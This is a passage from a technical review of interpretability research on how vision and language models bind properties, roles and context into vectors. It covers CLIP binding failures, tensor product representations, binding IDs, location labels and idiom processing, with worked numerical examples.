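The object vectors contain interactions, which could follow a general rule or be different for every object. If they follow a rule, the vector for "blue cube" should be predictable from other blue objects and other cubes. Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's scene embeddings from colour and shape labels. They left some objects out of the training scenes, then tested the predictions on scenes made only of those objects. They used linear probes trained on real embeddings to check whether the predictions contained the right concepts and objects.

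The best predictions contained the right concepts in 97% of image scenes and 100% of captions, but the right objects in only 17% of image scenes and 21% of captions. Making the predicting network much wider didn't solve the problem, and neither did using two methods based on decision trees. CLIP might still have a rule that none of these methods can learn, but that rule would not be simple.

This could explain why CLIP's image and caption embeddings don't match. If each encoder learns a separate interaction for every object, nothing ensures that both learn the same interaction for an object that rarely appears in training. If they learned a general rule instead, they would have fewer ways to differ.

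The matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues trained could have succeeded even if every object's interaction were arbitrary. Their scenes of simple shapes contain only 24 kinds of object, and one matrix can align 24 arbitrary vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They also say that their test doesn't measure generalisation to new combinations.

### Multiplying instead of adding

A network can avoid memorising objects by multiplying concept vectors entry by entry. Suppose "red" is (2, 1), "blue" is (1, 2), "square" is (3, 1) and "circle" is (1, 3). Multiplying within each object and then adding gives

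- red square and blue circle: (6, 1) + (1, 6) = (7, 7)
- blue square and red circle: (3, 2) + (2, 3) = (5, 5)

The two scenes now have different vectors. The rule also covers objects the network has never seen, because 50 colour vectors and 50 shape vectors are enough to calculate the products for all 2,500 objects.

To find out whether networks learn something like this, Uselis and colleagues trained their own models on artificial scenes, which were short sequences of symbols describing up to two objects. As in CLIP, one encoder produced a vector for the scene and another produced a vector for the query, which was a single concept or a whole object. The test scenes contained only objects that had never appeared in training.

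With enough variety in training, the models learned to bind properties to objects. They needed to see about half of the possible objects when there were 400, but about 30% was usually enough when there were 2,500 or more. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training increased from 30% to 40%. Recognising single concepts required much less variety.

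The next step was to fit three formulas to the embeddings. Here u and v are learned vectors, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the numbers 1 and 2 refer to the first and second objects:

- **Additive:** u(colour 1) + u(shape 1) + u(colour 2) + u(shape 2)
- **Product within each object:** the additive formula, plus v₁(colour 1) ⊙ v₁(shape 1) + v₂(colour 2) ⊙ v₂(shape 2)
- **Product across the scene:** the additive formula, plus v₁(colour 1) ⊙ v₁(shape 1) ⊙ v₂(colour 2) ⊙ v₂(shape 2)

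All three formulas predicted the concepts in new scenes well. The additive formula necessarily failed to predict the objects, while both product formulas succeeded. The product across the scene did best, especially when there were many possible objects. This formula needs separate v vectors for the first and second objects, because otherwise swapping the colours would change the order of multiplication without changing the result.

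Across about 500 models, those that bound new objects more accurately also fitted the scene-wide product better. This held for models trained on images of coloured squares, even when the squares overlapped. When Uselis and colleagues fitted the same formula to CLIP and DINOv2, it predicted the concepts but almost none of the objects.

The best formula for the successful models has a last term that multiplies across both objects, so it is not a sum of objects. CLIP's embeddings are closer to such sums but apparently rely on memorised objects. A model's embeddings can therefore be additive at the level of objects without binding properties to them well.

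Besides variety, these models had the advantage of training on queries with swapped properties as wrong answers, examples that CLIP would seldom encounter on the web. The experiment shows that a single vector can support binding for new objects, but variety alone might not have been enough.

### Does geometry rule out binding?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no amount of training could fix CLIP. They list four things that an ideal embedding space should do:

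- **Content:** give an image a higher score with the objects in it than with absent ones, and keep images of the same object close together even if its colour changes.
- **Binding:** give different embeddings to images with swapped properties.
- **Space:** distinguish images in which the same objects are in different places.
- **Negation:** give an image of a dog a low score with "not a dog".

They claim to prove that a space which meets the first requirement can't meet any of the others. For binding, the proof has three steps:

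1. An image of two objects should be as similar as possible to each of them and as dissimilar as possible to everything else. If the vectors for all objects add up to roughly zero, the best choice is the sum of the two object vectors, rescaled to length one.
2. Colouring an object should move its vector only slightly, in the direction of the colour's caption. A red car is then the "car" vector, shrunk a little, plus a small amount of "red". If red is equally typical of cars and balls, a red ball contains the same amount of "red".
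3. The embedding of a red car and a black ball is therefore a sum of "car", "ball", "red" and "black", and so is the embedding of a black car and a red ball.

The third step follows from the first two, but the requirements don't imply either of those. An image has to score higher with the objects it contains than with absent ones, but the difference doesn't have to be as large as possible. A coloured object has to move towards the colour's caption, but it can also move in other directions.

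The proof's conclusion depends on the assumption that the embeddings have no interaction term. Adding a small one, as an extra number in each embedding, makes content and binding compatible. The number is 0.1 for a red car with a black ball and −0.1 for the swapped scene, in both the images and their captions, and 0 for captions of single objects. All the embeddings are then rescaled to length one. The extra number doesn't affect which single objects score highest, but it raises an image's score with its own caption and lowers its score with the swapped caption.

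Kang and colleagues considered departures from their formula by adding random noise to the vectors in a simulation, and found that swapped scenes still had a cosine similarity of about 1. But CLIP only has to score the right caption higher than the wrong one, and it could still do that if the similarity is slightly below 1.

Lo restates the requirements for content and binding, then proves more generally that both can be met if no scene contains more objects than half the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, the limit is 256 objects. The models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch are a practical counterexample, since they recognise both concepts and objects using one vector per scene and cosine similarity. Neither Lo nor Uselis and colleagues cover space or negation, but Kang and colleagues' proofs for those also assume an optimum where only a ranking is required.

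Kang and colleagues' practical proposal is still useful. It keeps the vectors for every word and every image patch, compares each word with each patch, and trains a small network to score the resulting grid. This raised accuracy from 20% to 40% on one test of binding, where guessing would score 25%, and from 63% to 96% on another, where guessing would score 50%. But they also say that retraining CLIP or re-projecting its embeddings can't produce the missing properties, yet the matrix from Koishigarina and colleagues re-projects the embeddings and restored most of the binding on simple scenes.

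### Why training gives CLIP little reason to bind

If geometry permits binding, CLIP's failure must have another cause. Lo points to the training objective, which rewards CLIP for scoring an image's own caption above the captions of other images. When another caption is about something unrelated, such as a train or a sandwich, a list of the concepts in the image is enough to reject it. Binding helps only when the wrong caption contains the same concepts in a different arrangement.

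Lo calculates how much ignoring binding raises the loss when training compares one right caption with one wrong caption. When the wrong caption is a swap, a model that can't distinguish it from the right one has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If one wrong caption in a thousand is a swap, ignoring binding raises the average loss by at most about 0.0007, plus an amount that is tiny when the other comparisons are easy. Even reversing every binding would raise the average loss only slightly more, which may be why some models score below chance.

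Training on swapped captions should therefore help, and it usually does. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned this way, had an average distance of 0.32 between a caption and its swap, up from 0.24. Lo notes that NegCLIP was also trained on different data, so the swapped captions may not explain the whole change. Koishigarina and colleagues found that NegCLIP scored 75% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, about the same as the 74% they got with their matrix.

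### Binding errors in visual search

Newer vision-language models pass the vectors for all the image patches to a language model, which can attend to each patch separately, so they don't have to compress the image into one vector. They still make binding errors in crowded scenes. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) traces these errors to overlap between the vectors for different objects.

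In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, processed images of single letters in four colours and four shapes. In a *compositional* code, a red L should be somewhat similar to a red T and to a blue L, because it shares one concept with each. In a *conjunctive* code, every combination has its own unrelated vector. The similarities in the model had a correlation of 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The two ideal patterns also have a correlation of 0.63 with each other if sharing one concept counts as half a match, so the second figure is not a sign of conjunctive coding.

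A compositional code makes it hard to find a green T among green Ls and red Ts. The attention each object receives is proportional to the exponential of the inner product between a query vector and the object's vector. Suppose each matching concept adds 3 to this product, and the picture contains one green T and 49 distractors that share only its color or only its shape. The target gets a weight of e⁶ (about 403) and the distractors together get 49 × e³ (about 984), so the target receives only 29% of the attention. With a conjunctive code, each distractor would get e⁰ = 1, and the target would receive 89%.

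Haputhanthri and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5-VL. When only some distractors shared a concept with the target, attention went mainly to those. This correlation between attention and overlap doesn't by itself prove that the overlap causes the errors.

They then fine-tuned the model in two ways. One version answered immediately, and the other first listed each object's coordinates, shape and colour, one object at a time. Both were nearly perfect on pictures with one target, like those they had trained on. Only the version that listed objects still did well with more targets, even though extra targets should make the task easier. It also paid more attention to the target and much less to the distractors. In a counting task, the models trained on pictures with up to ten objects, and the accuracy of the version that answered immediately fell to 0% on larger numbers.

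Listing objects one at a time should especially help with a compositional code, because "green" plus "T" is ambiguous only if something else in the sum could be green or a T. But the training also taught the model to name each object's colour and shape, which may explain some of the improvement.

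## How do networks represent who did what to whom?

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so a plain sum of word vectors is the same for both. The problem is similar to that of the red square beside the blue circle, but here the network has to attach each noun to a role, such as subject or object. Wattenberg and Viégas survey several decades of proposed solutions. Most either multiply each word's vector by a matrix or vector for its role, or keep the words in separate vectors and mark which ones belong together.

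### A matrix for each role

If x is the vector for the subject and y the vector for the object, a network could store

r = Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), A changes nothing and B swaps a vector's two numbers. Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 1) + (3, 1) = (5, 2), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (1, 3) + (1, 2) = (2, 5).

A later layer can check whether cats are the subject by taking the inner product of r with A times the "cats" vector. If A and B are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, the directions for "cats" as subject and "cats" as object are nearly perpendicular, so they interfere little. Each additional role adds another full set of directions, which increases the interference.

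Repeating the process can represent a whole sentence tree. Each phrase gets the vector M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors for its two parts, and this vector then serves as c₁ or c₂ in the next phrase up. The order of matrix multiplication matters, so a word is encoded differently at each place in the tree.

Attention does something similar, because each attention head multiplies whatever it copies by its own matrix. The match isn't exact, because a head's matrix preserves only part of a vector and different heads don't necessarily write in perpendicular directions.

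An SAE trained on such activations would probably find one direction for "cats" as subject and another for "cats" as object, with nothing to link them. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates *echo features* and suggest they could complicate steering. Suppose a layer adds to each token a copy of the previous token, multiplied by A. If v is the direction for toxic content, toxicity has two directions, v for the current word and Av for the previous one. A probe trained only on text whose last word is harmless would find Av. Subtracting Av everywhere would then leave v in place, even if v has more influence on what the model writes next. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how the best vector for predicting a behaviour could differ from the best one for changing it.

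### Multiplying words by roles

The second approach is the *tensor product representation* (TPR), which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. It describes a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as words, in *roles*, such as subject and object. Each filler has a vector and so does each role. To combine them, multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role:

| | Subject, (1, 0) | Object, (1, 1) |
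|---|---|---|
| cats, (2, 1) | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 1, 1) |
| dogs, (1, 3) | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 3, 3) |

Adding up the products then gives (2, 0, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 3, 3) = (3, 1, 4, 3) when "cats" is the subject and "dogs" is the object. Swapping the two words gives (1, 0, 3, 0) + (2, 2, 1, 1) = (3, 2, 4, 1).

Recovering a filler is called *unbinding*. To find the subject, we use the vector (1, −1), whose inner product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. We split (3, 1, 4, 3) into (3, 1) and (4, 3) and take the inner product of each half with (1, −1). This gives (2, 1), the vector for "cats". Using (0, 1) instead gives (1, 3), the vector for "dogs". Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

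This code is additive over role-filler pairs and multiplicative within each pair. The subject and object contribute independently, but "cats" has no fixed vector because its contribution depends on its role. The two sentences differ by (0, −1, 0, 2), which is the interaction term between word and role. The representation is therefore additive if its parts are taken to be words in roles, but not if they are taken to be words alone.

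Linear probes can do unbinding because it only requires multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports that subject, verb and object probes calculated from a fitted TPR were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way. The three calculated probes use the same word vectors and differ only in which role they unbind.

One drawback is size, since a filler and a role with 1,000 numbers each produce a million numbers. Practical versions therefore compress the result, which introduces some error. Compression also makes the code similar to the first approach, because for a fixed role, multiplying the filler by the role vector and then compressing with a linear map has the same effect as multiplying the filler by a single matrix.

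Features also become harder to find, because m concepts can form m² pairs, each with its own direction. Wattenberg and Viégas point to an SAE that found no general feature for English prepositions but found separate ones for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry. This pairing of concepts could explain the result, but so could other things. An SAE might never learn features for pairs that are rare in the data.

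### Replacing activations with a formula

In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas found only mixed evidence that real networks use tensor products. McCoy and colleagues have since tested much larger models with a method called DISCOVER. A researcher first labels each input with fillers and roles. DISCOVER then learns a vector for every filler and role, plus a linear map that turns the sum of the filler-role tensor products into an activation of the right size. It fits the vectors and the map together to match the network's real activations as closely as possible. The researcher then replaces the real activations with the calculated ones and checks whether the network's output is still right.

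They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks still produced the right list at least 97% of the time on average, for every combination of task and type of network. Giving all the letters the same role, which discards their order, worked badly for these tasks but well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. Defining roles by the neighbouring letters gave 729 roles instead of 21 but worked less well, so DISCOVER doesn't succeed just by having more numbers to adjust.

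McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They took the activation at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence can collect, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no errors with either real or calculated activations. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order fitted better than roles based on grammar.

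With the complicated sentences, the decoder did better on calculated activations than on real ones, with accuracy rising from 71% to 96% at GPT-OSS's middle layer. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real activations follow the formula with some noise, which the calculation removes. But DISCOVER starts from the correct words and positions, so it could be supplying information the model has lost. A successful substitution shows that the calculated activations contain what the decoder needs, but the model's own activations may contain less.

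A separate decoder can't show that the language model itself uses this structure. The researchers therefore had GPT-OSS do arithmetic, solve syllogisms, predict the output of Python code and rewrite sentences in three ways. They replaced its activations in all 25 layers for the whole input except fixed wording. Accuracy stayed close to normal on all six tasks, with the largest drop, 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The best results required roles designed by hand for each task, with each token's activation containing that token and all earlier ones.

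The formula can preserve behaviour without fitting the activations very closely. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* fitted TPRs to simple sentences and reported an R² above 0.90 for three embedding models, but only "over 0.60" for three language models. The unexplained variance could be noise or could matter for other tasks.

### Moving a word to another role

If GPT-OSS uses this code, it should be possible to change a word's role without changing the word. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the product for "polite" as a description of the object and added the product for "polite" as a description of the subject. When asked to put the sentence in the present tense, GPT-OSS should then write "The polite economists stop the tourists." Edits that changed roles usually worked:

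| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

In some of the relative-clause examples, a verb also correctly changed from singular to plural. Across 31 types of edit, including ones that replaced a word or number, the average success rate was 90.3%.

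Changing only the word's own activation made edits that replaced a word only slightly less effective, but made edits that moved a word much less effective. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at its own token, while information about structure is also spread over later tokens.

### Is "cats-as-subject" just another concept?

Much of this evidence has a simpler explanation. A network could have one vector for "cats-as-subject" and an unrelated one for "cats-as-object", and add up the ones that apply to a given sentence. This is the linear representation hypothesis with a longer list of concepts. DISCOVER could imitate such a network by learning an arbitrary vector for each pair of concept and role.

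The two explanations often make the same prediction. In one experiment, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* gives a model the text "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a sentence about a linguist. At the right layer and token, this makes the model more likely to answer "linguist". Changing the activation by the difference that a TPR predicts has almost exactly the same effect, with a correlation above 0.999 across layers and tokens. This is strong evidence of additivity over roles, but the edit only exchanges "actor-as-subject" for "linguist-as-subject", so it would work equally well if each pair had its own unrelated vector.

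SAEs can't settle the question either. The same work built SAEs from the TPR formula, with one feature for each word in each role, and they reconstructed the activations with an average R² of 0.96. Separate features for "actor-as-subject" and "actor-as-object" can therefore reconstruct activations well even when a single rule produces both.

McCoy and colleagues object that using a separate vector for each word-role pair would require an enormous number of vectors. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, there would be a million pairs. Superposition makes room for many directions, so the number of pairs isn't a decisive objection, but the network would also have to learn each pair separately.

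Their better argument comes from leaving some pairs out of DISCOVER's training. If DISCOVER isn't trained on "scientist" as a subject, it can predict the vector for that pair only if a rule connects it to the others. Without such a rule, the best strategy is to place the familiar words and guess how the remaining words fill the remaining places. With three unfamiliar pairs, that guess is right one time in six. DISCOVER was much more accurate than that for the full-stop activations of all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. As a check, the researchers also tested DISCOVER on networks they had built with unrelated pair vectors, and it failed.

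This is good evidence against the simpler explanation, and it contrasts with CLIP, where nobody has found a simple rule for predicting the vectors of unseen objects. However, the researchers hid the pairs only from DISCOVER, so the language models could have seen "scientist" as a subject many times. McCoy and colleagues note that neural networks often fail when a familiar word appears in a new role, and suggest that networks may develop rule-like representations only for combinations that occur in training. So a rule can describe a network's vectors even if the network can't apply it to new cases.

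In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for similar rules in a network trained on Othello games. Ordinary linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. A probe built from products of square vectors and state vectors matched their 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters.

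The saving is smaller than it sounds because only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two directions per square, or 128 in total, are enough. The new probe uses 104 numbers from the activation, while a standard compression of the original probes needed about 120 to reach the same accuracy. The square vectors are more persuasive evidence, since about 60% of their nearest neighbours were adjacent squares on the real board, far more than in two control experiments. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself multiplies squares by states, but its 192 directions are clearly related.

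### Matching labels

A language model can also store this information across several vectors instead of one. Each token has its own activation, so the model can give two related tokens the same label and use that label to match them later. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) reports finding such labels, which it calls *binding IDs*.

In their main example, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. They propose that the activation at "Alice" is the sum of a vector for Alice and a vector for "pair 1", and that the activation at "France" contains its own version of the "pair 1" vector. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country with the matching pair vector.

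To test this, they estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts. They then used it to exchange the labels in LLaMA-30B:

| Labels exchanged between | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The countries | 0% | 3% |
| The people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of labels made the model match each person with the wrong country, and exchanging both sets restored the right match. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. Moving the activations to other positions barely changed the answers, so the label isn't the token's position in the text. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested, though on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

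Here the label is added to the word's representation, without multiplication. This works because each label-word pair stays in a separate activation. If the model summed the pairs into one vector, the result would be a bag of concepts, with no record of which label belonged to which word.

Feature searches can miss labels because the labels needn't mean anything. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a network only has to give different pairs clearly different labels, so the labels could be effectively random from one text to the next. An SAE or a probe would then find no consistent direction, even though the labels determine the answer. Other relations may be visible only when two tokens are compared. In BERT, after a suitable linear map, the squared distance between two words' activations roughly equals the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. This would follow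 from Pythagoras' theorem if each step added a vector of length one, perpendicular to the others.

### When the labels blur

With only two people and two countries, the pairs are easy to keep apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 pairs or triples. Earlier work had suggested that models find an answer by the position of its pair or triple in the list, such as second. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also use two other signals.

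Their method gives each signal a different answer. One text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. Another says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second text into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The model could then respond in three ways:

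- "Jam", if the activation says to look in the second group (the *positional* signal).
- "Ale", if it says to look for whatever goes with Ann (the *lexical* signal).
- "Pie", if it points directly to the word "pie" (the *reflexive* signal).

The reflexive signal is useful because models process text only from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", so the model can't use it to find the person who goes with tea. The model must first find a pointer to "Tim" some other way.

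In Gemma 2 2B, the positional signal worked well for the first and last groups in a list of 20, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Most answers that matched none of the three signals came from groups near the right position. This suggests that some binding errors occur because the label for, say, the ninth group is too similar to the labels for the eighth and tenth, and the other signals don't always correct the mistake.

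Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the model's answers by adding three terms to each candidate's score. The positional term was a bell curve that widened towards the middle of the list, and the other two each raised the score of one candidate. The predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual ones, where 1 means identical. An exact positional signal alone reached 0.44, worse than assigning every candidate the same probability (0.50). This is some evidence that the signals' effects on behaviour add up, but only approximately, because the signals strengthened or weakened one another when they pointed to nearby groups.

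Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups weakened the lexical signal and further blurred the positional one. With 10,000 extra tokens, the positional signal nearly disappeared in the first half of the list, except in the first group. This may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Locations as labels

Vision-language models seem to use an object's location as its label. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B a picture and a partial description, such as "This is an image with a red square and a". The model has to complete it with an object missing from the text. At the last token, the middle layers represented where that object was, and later layers represented its colour and shape. Attention heads in roughly layers 18 to 21 computed the location, and heads in layers 21 to 27 used it to retrieve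 the object's properties.

The researchers also swapped the locations of two objects inside the model. They calculated the average difference between two locations in the vectors that attention uses to find image patches, then added it to the vectors for one object's patches and subtracted it from those for the other's. When asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the other's colour 93–99% of the time. As with binding IDs, the network only needs to add a label, because the objects occupy different patches.

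Location signals were weaker when objects shared colours or shapes, which is also when the model made more mistakes. Assouel and colleagues tried to repair them by replacing the last token's activation at layer 18 with an average from pictures of more distinct objects, with the missing object in the same place:

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects with shared features | Shared features, repaired |
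|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair recovered about half the lost accuracy, so weak location signals do cause some of the errors. It might have been expected to recover more, since it gave the model the right location. Later heads may have overwritten the repair, or properties may be harder to retrieve when other objects look similar. It's also unclear why shared features weaken the location signals. The reason may be that the model has to use colour and shape to find the objects the text has already mentioned, and a red square is harder to find among other red things. This study covers only one model.

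### A linear map for each kind of fact

The relations so far came from the input. A language model also knows facts from training, such as which instrument Miles Davis played. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tests whether a single linear map can retrieve all the facts of one kind. If s is the activation for a subject such as "Miles Davis", the proposed approximation is

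answer vector ≈ βWs + b

where the matrix W, the vector b and the number β are the same for every musician. To find W, the method takes several example subjects and measures how a small change in each number of s would change each number in the model's answer vector. W is the average of these measurements, and b accounts for what remains.

For almost half of the relations tested, this map gave the same answer as the model over 60% of the time. It did badly on others, such as a company's CEO, which suggests that the model retrieves those facts in a less linear way. The map also did worse when applied to the subject before the early layers had processed it, so those layers contribute to retrieving the fact.

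Adding a fixed vector for the relation, as in word-vector arithmetic such as "Vietnam" + "capital", was much less accurate. So for these facts, the relation has to transform the subject vector, as the role matrices did at the start of this section.

A successful map doesn't prove that the model's own calculation is linear. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that the method assumes only that small changes in the subject have smooth effects. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance, so the map could work for subjects similar to the examples and fail for others.

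*Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear* (2024) reports some evidence of this in GPT-J, an open language model, using facts such as the colour of a banana. Linear retrieval generalised better for relations that the model already retrieved accurately, and between things with similar meanings. A linear map estimated from bananas should therefore work better for lemons than for taxis, even though all three are yellow. People's judgements of adjective-noun combinations depend on the noun in a similar way.

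## What happens when a word's meaning depends on its neighbours?

The additive formula gives each word one fixed vector. That can't be right for "hot dog", where "dog" loses its usual meaning. In milder cases, a word keeps some of its usual meaning, and the rest depends on the words around it.

### Senses, adjectives and idioms

"Ran" means something like "galloped" in "the horse ran" and "dissolved" in "the colour ran", but a fixed vector for "ran" has to represent both senses. Adding the word vectors can still roughly capture each phrase's meaning, because "horse" brings the sum closer to "gallop" and "colour" brings it closer to "dissolve". An additive network could therefore appear to represent the right sense without changing the vector for "ran".

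Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, gave this test to BERT and four similar models, which mostly passed. In BERT and a smaller version of it, the activation at "ran" alone was usually closer to the right word. A fixed vector for "ran" couldn't be closer to "gallop" in one phrase and to "dissolve" in the other. But the test had only 16 pairings of a phrase with a word.

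The formula predicts that changing "white" to "red" has the same effect on every noun. But white wine is yellowish and red wine is nearly purple, so the change affects "wine" differently from "car". "Fake" is even harder, because a fake gun isn't a gun, whereas a red car is both red and a car. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) notes that most earlier work on combining word vectors doesn't discuss such adjectives. Their effect also varies with the noun. A fake gun can't shoot, but a fake leg can hold someone up. In contexts that Llama 3 70B wrote for *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), one "fake leg" was custom-made for a young amputee, while a "fake stick" was a film prop. A network could add a fixed flag for "fake", as some seem to do for "not", but later layers would have to compute its effect on each noun.

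In idioms and opaque compounds, such as "hot dog" and "Red Cross", the interaction term contains most of the meaning. Knowing what "hot soup" and "big dog" mean doesn't help predict that a "hot dog" is a sausage, so a network has to learn each case separately. A less extreme example, from *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (Mi, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), is "spill the beans", in which "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to secrets. The phrase could be a sum of two unusual meanings, whereas "kick the bucket" doesn't divide up in this way.

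### Where the interaction can hide

Researchers test whether a phrase vector is the sum of its parts in two ways, which can give opposite answers. They can run the network on "hot", "dog" and "hot dog" separately, or they can run it only on "hot dog" and use the activations at the two words as the parts. Suppose that a vector's three numbers stand for heat, animals and food, and that the baseline is zero:

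| | "hot" | "dog" | Sum | Phrase vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word by itself | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 3) |
| Each word inside "hot dog" | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 3) |

The first test gives an interaction of (−1, −2, 3), and the second gives none. The second sum works only because attention has already changed the vector for "dog" to represent food, so the vectors being added already include the interaction. Additive composition requires "dog" to have the same vector in every phrase, so the second result doesn't demonstrate it. If we reused (0, 0, 3) for "dog" in "big dog", the sum would represent a large sausage instead of a large animal.

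The second test can also succeed by definition, because researchers often compute a phrase's vector by averaging the activations at its words.

In language models, a word's activation can include meaning that comes from its neighbours. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) compared Gemma 2-2B's activations at the last word of "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy". By layer 4, their cosine similarity was about 0.6, while for variants such as "a slice of cake" it stayed below about 0.45. The activation at "cake" therefore already contained some of the figurative meaning. Attention moved information between the idiom's words in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning appeared over the next two layers. Several attention heads were active for many idioms, but each idiom used its own direction within them, which suggests that the model stores idioms case by case.

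Oh et al. (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, tested whether the early layers cause this change. They gave Llama-3.2-1B sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" or "sick" fits the figurative meaning and "angry" or "mad" fits the literal one. All 245 idioms they used also had a plausible literal meaning. When they replaced the output of layer 1's attention at the idiom with an average, the total probability of the figurative continuations fell by 0.30 and that of the literal ones rose by 0.16. Doing the same after layer 4 had almost no effect.

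They also copied activations from selected early components into a sentence about kicking a container. This made the figurative continuations more likely and the literal ones less likely, while copying from random components changed almost nothing. The literal meaning doesn't disappear, though, since one route to the final prediction favours the figurative reading and a more direct one favours the literal reading. A sentence before the idiom can also shift the model towards one reading, starting from the earliest layer. So even the activations for "kick the bucket" depend on what came before.

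The same problem affects any concept vector estimated in one context and used in another. A later section covers one example, truth directions that shift with a premise.

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, replaced one or both words in the input with a blank token to avoid having to choose vectors for the parts. They calculated the interaction term from the model's predictions instead of its activations, so it measures whether the words' effects on those predictions add up. They then divided the term's length by the length of the prediction vector with both words present. In BERT, two words from the same fixed expression interacted more than an average pair the same distance apart. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, this happened only when the words were further from each other and from the word being predicted. The predictions were probabilities,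 which usually don't add up even when the scores they are computed from do, so only the comparison between expressions and other pairs is informative.

### Adding up compounds

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, made the most detailed recent comparison of ways to combine the vectors of two words. They encoded each word separately, so attention couldn't mix information from one word into the other's vector. Their main dataset, LADEC, has 8,956 English compounds, including "bookstore", "hotdog" and "hamstring". They tested BERT and embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI.

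The table shows the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings. Here u and v are the vectors for the first and second words, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

| Method | Formula | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | u + v | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Weighted addition | αu + βv | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
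| Multiplication | u ⊙ v | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |
| Dilation | (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | Au + Bv, with learned matrices A and B | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.932 |
| Small neural network | learned | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.932 |

Dilation stretches v in the direction of u by an amount that depends on λ. Like weighted addition, it produces a weighted sum of u and v, so it's unsurprising that the two methods score almost the same.

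For the three newer models, simple addition averages 0.772 and ridge regression, the best learned method, averages 0.868. Ridge regression is also additive in this report's sense, because "book" contributes the same vector, Au, to every compound that starts with "book", though Au isn't the embedding of "book" by itself. So ridge regression's higher average isn't evidence of interactions between the words.

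The neural network did no better than ridge regression, even though it could have learned interactions. This is weak evidence against interactions because the comparison was unfair. Unlike ridge regression, the network could only make predictions within a small part of a space with 768 to 3,072 dimensions, because its last hidden layer has only 128 neurons.

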